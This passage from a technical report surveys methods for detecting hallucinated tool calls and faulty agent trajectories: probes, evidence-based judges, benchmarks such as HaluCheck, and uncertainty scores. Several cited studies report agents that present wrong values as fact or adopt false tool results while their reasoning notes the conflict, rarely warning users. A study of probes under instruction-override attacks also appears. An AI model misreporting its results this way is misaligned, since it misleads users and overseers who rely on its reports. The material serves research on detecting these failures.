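| Probe: accuracy | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
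| Probe: precision | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Probe: recall | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Repeated calls: accuracy | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Repeated calls: precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Repeated calls: recall | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy if nothing is flagged | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The paper's headline figure is 86% accuracy on GPT-OSS-20B, but the probe missed 47% of that model's hallucinated calls. On Qwen-7B, about two-thirds of the probe's flags were false alarms, and a detector that never flagged anything would have been more accurate.

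Healy and colleagues write that their probe has higher recall than the baselines on all three models. But the probe's figures average over correct and hallucinated calls, while the baselines' figures cover only hallucinated calls. On hallucinated calls, the probe's recall was higher only for Qwen-7B.

Even the corrected comparison is rough. The baselines' scores for Llama imply that about 24% of their test calls were hallucinated, not 43%, so the probe and the baselines may have been tested on different calls. The probe's detailed results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama cover all 2,411 calls collected for each model. The paper describes a 20% test set, which would have contained 482 calls, so these results may include training calls.

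Repeating the call probably worked well because a calculator request usually has one right call, so disagreement between the repeated calls suggests an error. The probe's main advantage is that it needs no repeated calls. Healy and colleagues describe the computation it adds as negligible, although they give no timings. They also give no separate results for the five kinds of error, so it is unclear whether the probe detects a bypassed tool as well as it detects a bad argument.

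Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in a larger study, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They collected calls from 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and trained linear probes on the last token of each call, leaving out the models that made the most errors. Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.80. They did best in the middle to late layers, which suggests that the final layer, which Healy and colleagues used, was not the ideal choice. They also did better on 70-billion-parameter models than on models of about 8 billion. Using the model's average confidence in the words of the call instead of a probe gave an AUROC of 0.80 for the large models and 0.62 for the smaller ones.

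The probes could also detect kinds of error that were missing from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models. One kind of error they covered, which ordinary software checks would miss, is an argument of the right type with the wrong value, such as a real booking number that belongs to another guest.

False alarms are still a serious obstacle. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, the probes had to flag about 34% of the correct calls from the large models and 50% to 60% of those from the smaller ones. If false alarms were independent from call to call, a 34% rate would interrupt 87% of five-call tasks in which every call was correct.

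Both studies judge a call against the request that led to it. Their labelling would count the hotel's cancellation call as correct, because it used exactly the booking numbers the planner had given. The error was in the payments agent's earlier message, which was not a tool call.

### Tasks unlike the training data

A probe uses whatever separates right from wrong in its training examples, including features that have little to do with truth. Kossen and colleagues noticed this with a set of biomedical questions, many of them yes-or-no. Yes-or-no answers leave little room for different meanings, so a probe could predict semantic entropy well just by recognising the type of question.

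Shortcuts like this can fail on new material. For five 8-billion-parameter models, Yeats and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98 when the training and test calls both came from Glaive. When one set came from Glaive and the other from a different collection, the best results for wrong-value errors were about 0.70 to 0.75. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports a worse result for text. Linear probes and more elaborate detectors performed almost at random outside their training data, even when moved between similar question-answering tasks.

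Broader training seems to help. Obeso and colleagues' probes kept an AUROC of about 0.87 on medical answers to unfamiliar prompts, and they detected wrong solutions to maths problems fairly well. But probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts. A hotel that wanted to probe its bookings agent would probably need labelled calls to its own booking system, and more whenever the tools changed.

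### Probes on agents that work over many steps

Several studies from 2026 have tested probes on whole tasks, with mixed results. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) scored the individual steps of agents working in simulated banking, travel and office software, using three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without an attack, the probes had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70. The average uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities over the call, a score covered in a later section, did better, at 0.72 to 0.80. When an attacker tried to override the system's instructions, the AUROC of the probe on the largest model fell to 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

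This is weak evidence against probes in general. Differences remained statistically significant after correction only for that one model under that one attack. The probes read the final layer just before the model began its call, so they had no access to the arguments it then wrote. They also had only 1,027 training steps across the three models.

Other researchers have tried to predict whether the whole task will fail. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes on agents that crafted items in a text game or shopped on a simulated website. The agents used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. A separate probe estimated the risk of failure in each of the first six rounds, and a program stopped the agent if the risk was too high. With thresholds meant to let 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded finish, this reduced the number of generated tokens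 by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and the environment. The hidden states helped predict failure even in the first round, when predictions from the agent's visible behaviour were barely better than chance.

A probe can achieve this by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything wrong with the current attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs, of which the predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties 18 and gets one wrong. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90, although it uses no information about individual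 attempts. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested probes on two open models that had attempted 500 programming tasks ten times each. They took hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns and compared successes only with failures of the same model on the same task. The average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The probes could still read from the hidden states which code repository the agent was working in and how long the record had become. For one of the models, the data were enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

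These results do not flatly contradict those of Ruan and colleagues, who kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks. Even with that separation, a probe can learn what a hard task looks like. Ruan and colleagues' agents also ran on small models, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures of weaker models were easier to predict from behaviour. Giving up on hard tasks may be a sensible way to save computing costs. But the hotel manager needs to know whether this particular set of cancellations has gone wrong, and early probes have so far offered little help with that.

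A warning of failure also does not identify the failing step. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil (2026) tested reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and found no single probe that located that step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that if a developer averages the hidden states of all the steps so far, each new step counts for less as the record grows. In a record of 20 equally long steps, the last contributes 5% of the average, so a sudden error there could easily go unnoticed. Scoring each step separately avoids this but creates more chances for a false alarm.

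### Access to the model

A probe's weights are specific to one model. The three models in Healy and colleagues' study have hidden states of 2,880, 3,584 and 4,096 numbers, so a probe for one could not run on another. Labelled examples are easier to share between models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for one model on text written by another and lost at most 0.02 in AUROC. *FacLens* (2025), a probe that predicts from the question alone whether a model will answer it wrongly, uses similarities between models' hidden states to transfer from one model to another.

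A more basic requirement is access to the hidden states. Companies that sell closed models return text and sometimes word probabilities, but generally not the weights or hidden states. If the hotel's planner ran on one company's closed model and its payments agent on another's, the hotel could probe neither. The companies could run their own probes and return the scores, but the hotel would depend on them to do so.

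Open models can also present practical problems. Yeats and colleagues generated their calls with vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly, which at the time exposed only the final layer. To reach the middle layers, they had to pass each finished call through the model again in different software. The second pass still takes much less computation than generating ten new answers, but it loses some of the speed that makes probes attractive.

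When a model's weights are closed, researchers can have an open model read its text and probe the open model instead. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC on text written by other models. The probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller model reading it doesn't have the knowledge to recognise some true statements.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) applies this approach to answers based on a supplied source, which the reader can check for support. Linear probes on four open models reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions of data. When asked for a verdict in words, the Qwen models among the four reached only 0.66 to 0.73. The probes were well calibrated on the whole collection, where 35% of the outputs were hallucinated. On text from two models that hallucinated only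 about 10% of the time, the probes' F1 fell to 0.40.

The hotel could use an open reader to examine the payments agent's message alongside the search result, whichever company supplied the agent. The reader's hidden states would contain no information about how the agent arrived at its message, so the probe would have to detect the conflict between the message and the warning about 30 April.

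## HaluCheck: checking against evidence in texts and in agent trajectories

Checking a model's output against evidence doesn't require repeated samples or access to hidden states, so it works on agents that run on closed models. But the quality of the evidence limits how reliable the verdict can be.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Most evidence-based detectors check one claim at a time, as *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) does to score long texts. The procedure has four steps.

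1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A program finds evidence for each claim. If the model wrote from memory, the program searches a source such as Wikipedia. If the model worked from documents, the evidence is already in its prompt.
3. A checker decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It may be an entailment model, a fairly small classifier trained to tell whether a passage entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. It may also be an LLM judge that reads the passage alongside the claim.
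4. The program combines the verdicts. The FActScore of a text is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. A detector that has to give a yes or no can flag any text with at least one unsupported claim.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model uses passages from the web to explain how to prepare for an ultrasound. The model recommends waiting until week 17 of pregnancy to learn the baby's sex and booking a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures".

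| Claim | Evidence in the passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An ultrasound can show the sex from week 17 | Week 17 at the earliest | Supported |
| The time for a 3D ultrasound is weeks 20 to 32 | Weeks 20 to 32 | Supported |
| The best pictures come in weeks 20 to 32 | Weeks 24 to 30 | Contradicted |

The FActScore is 2/3, or 0.67. The second and third claims come from the same sentence, and most of that sentence matches the passage, so a checker that judged the sentence as a whole could easily have marked it as supported. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, 40% of the sentences also mixed supported and unsupported facts.

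Giving an LLM judge evidence greatly changes its verdicts. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the claims in another model's biographies were true, it labelled 82% of them as true, although human reviewers had found support for only 42%. Given relevant Wikipedia passages, it labelled 48% as true.

The best automatic FActScores came within two percentage points of the human ones. These are average scores, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a Llama-based checker, but the Llama-based one often estimated the average more accurately because its errors were more evenly balanced. A detector has to get the individual verdicts right, since false alarms add up over the 35 or so facts in a biography, as they do over the steps of a trajectory.

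Calling a large model for every claim is also expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a checker with 770 million parameters, trained on errors that GPT-4 wrote for that purpose. The checker matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost.

RAGTruth, the source of the ultrasound example, has become a standard test for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and a model answers from them. It contains nearly 18,000 responses from six models. Human annotators marked each stretch of text that conflicted with the documents or had no basis in them. They counted a true statement as a hallucination if the documents didn't contain it, but tagged it separately so that other researchers could exclude it.

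As an LLM judge, GPT-4-turbo caught 98% of the hallucinated responses in RAGTruth, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on part of RAGTruth, and it caught 81%, with 23% of its flags being false alarms. Both models are now very old. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on RAGTruth and three similar collections, and found that an LLM judge often did about as well as detectors trained on labelled examples.

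### How HaluCheck plants errors

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as judges of both texts and agent trajectories. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, has about 42,000 pairs in English and Chinese. Each pair has a sound item and a version of it with a planted error.

Language models created the texts about real people, places and things by altering Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. In one passage, an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 became a Norwegian duo formed in 1985. A separate set of texts describes things that don't exist, such as a kingdom called Virell.

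The trajectories came from five public collections, in which agents search for information, query databases, write code and shop online. A language model planted one of three kinds of error in a single turn of each trajectory, then adjusted the later turns to keep the trajectory coherent.

- In planning, the agent adopts an unsupported premise and acts on it. One agent was looking for a science fiction film with a particular Australian actor. In the altered version, it assumes that local actors mostly appear in local productions and decides to check Australian films first.
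- In tool use, the agent invents a tool or an argument, or supplies an argument that doesn't fit the task. An agent might search for flights to Berlin when the user wants to go to Paris.
- In reading tool results, the agent makes a sound call but distorts or omits part of what comes back. In one case a database returns the ID 5 for an author and the agent reports 8. The payments agent's false message at the hotel would belong here.

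Three models from different developers wrote the errors, and Qiu and colleagues kept an item only if all three rated it highly. People then checked a sample of 100 items from each set. They accepted about 98% of the changes to texts, 92% of those to English trajectories and 84% of those to Chinese ones.

### How HaluCheck scores uncertainty

A judge could label each item "hallucinated", "sound" or "uncertain". A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "uncertain" 0.5. Half of the test items were hallucinated, so a judge would score 50% by guessing, flagging everything, flagging nothing or always answering "uncertain".

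The half-points can hide differences between judges. On the English texts about real things, GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" 55.6% of the time and had an accuracy of 65.3%. Half-points for those answers contributed 27.8 percentage points of that accuracy. The other 37.5 came from the 44.4% of texts on which it made a decision, so about 84% of its decisions were correct.

On the English descriptions of invented things, Gemini 3 Flash had a recall of 93.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 53.4%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93.2% of the descriptions and flagged the rest, and neither model accepted any of them as genuine.

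### Results on texts and trajectories

The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the 14 judges. The last column shows how often each judge found the root step in the English trajectories it had correctly flagged.

| | Real-entity texts, English | Real-entity texts, Chinese | Trajectories, English | Trajectories, Chinese | Root step, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 84.4 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 76.2 |
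| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 63.1 | 72.4 | 50.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 68.6 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5 | 59.5 | 70.6 | 45.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 52.8 | 66.6 | 54.9 | 65.3 |

The best accuracy was almost 85% on texts, but 72.4% on English trajectories and 64.6% on Chinese ones. Twelve of the 14 judges scored between 45% and 53% on the Chinese trajectories, which is close to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored exactly 50% there and never answered "uncertain", so it must have flagged sound trajectories as often as hallucinated ones.

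The main problem appears to be false alarms. The judges' average recall was about 73% for planning errors and 82% to 84% for the other two kinds, or roughly 80% overall. Their average accuracy was 68% in English and 51% in Chinese. If recall was similar in both languages, the judges wrongly flagged about 44% of sound English trajectories and 78% of sound Chinese ones.

Language may not explain the gap, because Qiu and colleagues built the Chinese set from different material and a smaller share of its planted errors were valid. But if 16% of the planted errors were not really errors, a perfect judge would lose only about 8 points of accuracy. The scoring also assumes the original trajectories are correct, so a judge would get no credit for finding a mistake by the original agent.

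Qiu and colleagues conclude that agent trajectories are harder to judge than texts. This holds for the Chinese data and for the strongest judges, but at least eight of the 14 models did better on the English trajectories than on the English texts about real things. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, scored 70.6% on the trajectories and 63.5% on the texts. The two tasks require different abilities. In the main experiment, the judges had no documents to check the texts against, so they had to rely on memory, which favors large recent models. A trajectory contains its own evidence, including the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results, and the judge has to compare this evidence with what the agent did. HaluCheck's trajectory scores are therefore the better guide to evidence-based detection.

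The root-step figures overstate how well judges locate errors because they leave out every hallucinated trajectory that the judge missed. If a judge flagged 80% of the hallucinated trajectories and found the root step in 76.2% of those, it would locate the error in 61% of all hallucinated trajectories. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the best root-step score in Chinese, 68.1%, but its accuracy at deciding whether a trajectory was hallucinated was 46.1%.

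The newest models in the test, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4, date from the first half of 2026. The Llama models are from 2024 and the Qwen3 models from 2025. Qiu and colleagues did not test any Claude models. Stronger judges have since become available and may well score higher.

### Thinking, web search and further training

Qiu and colleagues tried three ways to improve the judges. They first compared five Qwen3 models with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Thinking helped the models find and correct errors in texts about real things. For instance, one passage linked Samsung's televisions to the webOS operating system. With thinking on, the judge identified webOS as LG's system and Tizen as Samsung's. On texts about invented things, thinking made the models flag more often and answer "uncertain" less often.

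Giving the same models web search results generally helped more than thinking did. Weak models gained the most, though they could still trail the best models without search. For agents, the benefit depends on whether the relevant facts are public. A web search could have shown which company makes webOS, but not whether a hotel guest had paid a deposit.

In the third attempt, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on HaluCheck itself, using 5,000 examples each of Chinese texts, English texts and English trajectories. Both models improved on HaluCheck items they had not seen. On three outside collections, they did much better than before on Chinese texts but worse on English texts and agent trajectories. The researchers suspect that the outside collections contain different kinds of error and more complicated contexts. Probes also lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, so a developer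 can't assume that either kind of trained detector will work on a new agent.

### Planted and natural errors

Researchers who plant errors know what each error is, where it starts and what the correct version was, and they can make equal numbers of each kind and difficulty. Natural errors are rarer, and finding them takes expensive human work. But planted errors depend on the instructions given to the models that insert them. Niu and colleagues warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones, and *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, makes the same point about detectors' scores. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, detectors scored considerably lower on natural answers from retrieved documents than on HaluEval, an older benchmark that consists largely of deliberately produced hallucinations.

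Qiu and colleagues reply that HaluCheck scores correlate with how well judges detect natural hallucinations. They tested the same 14 judges on natural hallucinations and compared the scores. For texts, the correlation in accuracy was 0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English, which strongly supports their view.

The support is much weaker for agents. The natural errors came from AgentHallu, the collection by Liu and colleagues that a later section covers. Judges' recall on HaluCheck and AgentHallu had a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation for accuracy was only 0.17, which is not statistically significant. A judge that flags readily will have high recall on both collections, whether or not it can distinguish good trajectories from bad ones. Accuracy also penalises false alarms, and a judge's accuracy rank on HaluCheck was a poor predictor of its rank on AgentHallu. Two features of the comparison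 may have lowered the accuracy correlation. Most of the judges had similar accuracies on the English trajectories, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and most of AgentHallu's trajectories are hallucinated, so frequent flagging benefits accuracy more there than on HaluCheck.

Planted errors can still be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors planted in scientific peer reviews, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 hallucinations. The detector caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, there were about 250 false alarms, and only 7% of the flags were correct.

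### When the tool result is wrong

Claim-by-claim checking also works on whole trajectories. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied it to six agents that search the web and write reports in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*. Their program compares each claim in a report with the documents the agent cited for it, using an entailment model first and an LLM judge where needed. If the cited documents don't support the claim, the program checks everything else the agent retrieved. It classifies the claim as attributed to the wrong source if it finds support there, and as made up otherwise. On 100 tasks chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations, the agents made up 10% to 15% of their claims and attributed another 7% to 21% to the wrong source.

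Zhan and colleagues treat the search engine as an outside source and look only for errors that the model introduces. But an observation can be wrong. If an agent repeats a wrong observation accurately, its statement is false but isn't a faithfulness hallucination, and a check against the trajectory will pass it. FActScore has the same limitation, since it assumes that its source is reliable and doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues found a search-based model that credited a film producer with several awards for one film. Wikipedia's text agreed, but a table in Wikipedia correctly listed only one award.

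Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often such errors get past a check. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made the tools fail in nine ways. When a tool refused access, the agents usually reported that they couldn't get the data. When it returned only part of the data without an error message, they stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the correct sum of the rows it had received, but the full table added up to $48,750.

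The researchers then added a monitor that checked whether the main values in the final answer appeared in some tool result, and recalculated sums and averages from the retrieved rows. A stronger language model also checked for problems once an error had appeared. Across all nine kinds of failure, the monitor cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. For partial data, it cut them only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the rate was 40.7% with a version that used only code for its checks. Recalculating the revenue from the truncated rows would give $32,000 again. Telling the agents never to invent a value did not help with partial data, because they had not detected that anything was missing.

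Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered tool results instead of shortening them. In one test, the search results named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. On average, 14 models included the false content in their final answers in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries by another language model and 35.5% for calculations. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because the models still adopted the false search result 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without a search.

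When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and included the right number in 64% to 73%. Yet across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content warned the user. A detector that compared the agent's reasoning with its answer might catch some of these cases, which a comparison with the tool result would miss.

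Yang and colleagues also trained probes on three open models to distinguish correct from altered calculations, and the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99. The task was fairly easy because half of the altered numbers had the wrong sign, and the result may not carry over to a plausible but wrong name or date. Instructing agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations, but only from 75.4% to 70.0% for search.

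A result can look reasonable and still be wrong. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a tool that returns a sales figure for the wrong store. The figure is positive and within the normal range, so only a comparison with the source table can expose the mistake.

Suppose the hotel's search tool had listed bookings 114 and 131 without the warning about the bank data. The payments agent could then have faithfully reported that both were unpaid. The trajectory would have supported every message and cancellation, but the guest with booking 131 would still have lost the room. To prevent this, a checker would need evidence from outside the trajectory, such as the date of the last payment file from the bank. Ordinary software could compare that date with the deadline and block cancellations until the file for 30 April had arrived.

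## Uncertainty scores tested on tool-using agents

An uncertainty score estimates how likely an output is to be wrong without checking it against evidence. It can come from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, from disagreement between repeated samples, as in semantic entropy, or from the model's stated confidence. Most tests of these scores have used single answers. An agent produces many outputs before it reaches a result, and its user mainly wants to know whether that result will be right.

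Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether uncertainty scores designed for single answers can predict if an agent will complete its task. Task failure is a broader target than hallucination, so a score that predicts it well isn't necessarily a good hallucination detector.

### Five models on four sets of tasks

The five models were gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. They differ widely in ability, but none was among the strongest models available when the paper appeared in August 2026.

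One set of 200 tasks came from BFCL-v4, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model makes the right tool calls over several turns. The other three sets, from τ²-bench, simulate customer service and contain 50 airline, 114 telecom and 114 retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records. For most tasks, a program grades the run by checking the final state of the records or settings. Success rates ranged from 5% for gpt-oss-20b on BFCL-v4 to 80% for Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks.

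Each model did every task once at a temperature of 0 and three more times at 0.7. The researchers tested how well the scores predicted whether the first run, called the reference run, had succeeded. The agents wrote their tool calls as ordinary text, which let the researchers read the probability of every token. Commercial services often don't return these probabilities for tool calls made in the usual way.

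### Three ways to score a trajectory

The cheapest scores use token probabilities. If a tool call or message has *L* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>L</sub>, its confidence can be the geometric mean

*s* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>1/*L*</sup>.

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.78. The developer then has to combine the confidences from each turn into one number. If three turns have confidences of 0.95, 0.78 and 0.97, the mean is 0.90, the minimum is 0.78, the first is 0.95 and the last is 0.97. Taking the minimum assumes that a run is only as safe as its weakest turn. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried the plain product of the token probabilities and a measure based on entropy, and combined each across turns in the same four ways.

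The second family measures agreement between the reference run and the three resampled runs. One version compares the sets of actions, where an action is either a message to the user or a call to a particular tool. If *A* is the reference run's set and *A*<sub>j</sub> is the set from resampled run *j*, the score for *m* resampled runs is

(1/*m*) Σ |*A* ∩ *A*<sub>j</sub>| / |*A* ∪ *A*<sub>j</sub>|.

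Suppose the hotel's system searches the bookings, cancels some and sends a message. Two of its three resampled runs do the same, and the third searches and sends a message but cancels nothing. The overlaps are 1, 1 and 2/3, which average to a score of 0.89. This version ignores the arguments, so a run that cancelled bookings 114 and 131 would count as agreeing perfectly with one that cancelled only 114.

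Judged equivalence avoids this problem. A separate language model compares the reference run with each resampled run and judges whether both reached the same outcome, whatever route they took. The score is the share of resampled runs judged to match. The judge doesn't assess whether the outcome was correct. Its "same outcome" verdicts had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.93 when checked against the records in the airline and retail simulations.

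In the third family, the model reads the transcript up to its final action and assesses its own work. In one version, the score is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether it completed the task. In another, the model answers yes or no and states a probability.

### Useful but uneven results

The table gives the average AUROC over the five models, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The token-probability rows use the geometric mean, and self-assessment is the probability of "True". The last row is a simple baseline that Bouchard and Chauhan ran on the τ²-bench tasks. It predicts that runs with fewer turns are more likely to have succeeded.

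| | BFCL-v4 | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, mean | 0.63 (0.52–0.70) | 0.34 (0.17–0.52) | 0.41 (0.34–0.53) | 0.55 (0.47–0.69) |
| Token probabilities, minimum | 0.61 (0.45–0.68) | 0.44 (0.37–0.59) | 0.46 (0.24–0.60) | 0.59 (0.52–0.72) |
| Token probabilities, first turn | 0.59 (0.53–0.66) | 0.50 (0.33–0.55) | 0.51 (0.23–0.70) | 0.57 (0.52–0.61) |
| Token probabilities, last turn | 0.50 (0.36–0.56) | 0.51 (0.48–0.55) | 0.48 (0.43–0.64) | 0.52 (0.44–0.67) |
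| Action-set overlap | 0.72 (0.68–0.77) | 0.54 (0.22–0.82) | 0.69 (0.38–0.85) | 0.70 (0.64–0.74) |
| Self-assessment | 0.79 (0.75–0.85) | 0.44 (0.23–0.66) | 0.69 (0.61–0.85) | 0.65 (0.59–0.71) |
| Number of turns | – | 0.71 (0.67–0.78) | 0.65 (0.40–0.83) | 0.61 (0.51–0.74) |

Token probabilities worked moderately well on BFCL-v4 and poorly in customer service. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers combined scores across turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the plain product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. For gpt-4o-mini, the lowest per-turn geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks, so a developer who chose that rule using retail data would have trusted the wrong telecom runs.

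Self-assessment was the best of these scores on BFCL-v4 and needs only one extra pass over the transcript, but on the airline tasks it was worse than guessing for three of the five models. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of those tasks, yet self-assessment had an AUROC of 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3, so task ability doesn't explain the difference. The calibration errors of the two self-assessment scores ranged from 0.05 for one model on telecom tasks to 0.56 elsewhere.

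Judged equivalence averaged 0.68 over the 15 combinations of model and customer-service domain, and reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks. Comparing only the final messages, the closest equivalent of sampling several answers to a question, was usually less accurate. The final message is often just a report of what the agent did, and two runs can end with similar reports after making different changes to the records.

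All these figures have wide intervals. The 95% interval typically extended 0.10 on either side of the AUROC in sets with at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and 0.17 in the eight smaller sets. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for every model, but the gap was clearly larger than chance only for Qwen3.5-9B. Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 were below 0.5, but only 21 had intervals entirely below it.

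Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that uncertainty scores used on answers are often useful on trajectories too, but unevenly, and that developers should test a score again for each model and domain. However, failing runs tend to be longer, so a score could do fairly well just by reflecting length. Averaged over the three customer-service domains, counting turns had an AUROC of 0.66, close to the 0.68 of judged equivalence and the 0.64 of action-set overlap, and above the 0.59 of self-assessment. The researchers didn't combine the turn count with the other scores, so the study doesn't show how much those scores add to it. Like the execution-quality flags discussed in the section on Trajel, a run's length can indicate a problem without identifying any false statement.

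Like semantic entropy, agreement between runs can miss errors that the model repeats. The judge found the same outcome 95% of the time when two runs of a task both succeeded, and 40% of the time when both failed. Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts at 31 of the 50 airline tasks, and its action-set overlap had an AUROC of 0.22 across all 50.

### The cost of running a task again

Three extra runs roughly quadruple the compute a task needs. More runs would probably help, since the average AUROC of judged equivalence in customer service rose from 0.63 with one resampled run to 0.68 with three. The researchers also tried a method that needs less compute on gpt-4o-mini's airline runs. They kept each transcript fixed and resampled only the next action at every turn, without carrying it out. The best resulting score had an AUROC of just 0.59, but this is weak evidence because the set had only 12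 successes.

Rerunning a task also requires an environment that the developer can reset. τ²-bench can start each run with a fresh copy of the airline's records. In a live system, the first run may already have sent an email or deleted a file, so a second run would start from a different state and could do more damage. Even if the hotel had a safe copy of its booking system, the agreement scores compare finished runs, so to stop a wrong cancellation it would have to delay the real one until every run in the copy had finished.

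### Why step scores do not add up

A score for each step could give an earlier warning and would not need repeated runs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with its own experiments, describe four obstacles to using single-answer methods this way. (They are a different group from the Lin and colleagues who sorted agent hallucinations by stage.)

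- Errors compound because each action depends on the agent's earlier outputs. Even with independent steps that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right falls to 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100.
- Tools and the environment add uncertainty of their own. If the bank's data are incomplete, no measurement of the model's confidence can reveal it.
- Feedback often comes only at the end of a task, and it may be unclear whether an intermediate step was right. This leaves few labels for testing or calibrating a step score.
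- A risk estimate doesn't determine what to do. Two situations can carry the same risk when one is easy to put right and the other isn't.

The fourth obstacle leads to the intervention advantage, the expected benefit of stepping in minus that of continuing. Suppose a check costs the hotel £5 and always catches the error. If a cancellation has a 10% chance of being wrong and a mistake costs £300, checking gains £25 on average. If a draft report also has a 10% chance of being wrong but costs only £2 to correct, checking loses £4.80 on average. A single alarm threshold would treat the two cases alike because the chance of error is the same.

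#### Two steps that are each right 80% of the time

Suppose an agent has to get two steps right, and a detector gives each a confidence of 0.80. Over many tasks, each step is right 80% of the time, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. The chance that both steps are right still depends on how often their errors occur in the same run. If the errors are independent, it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If they always occur together, it is 80%. If they never do, 20% of runs fail at the first step and another 20% at the second, leaving 60%.

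In general, if the two steps are right with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes, then

P(both right) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

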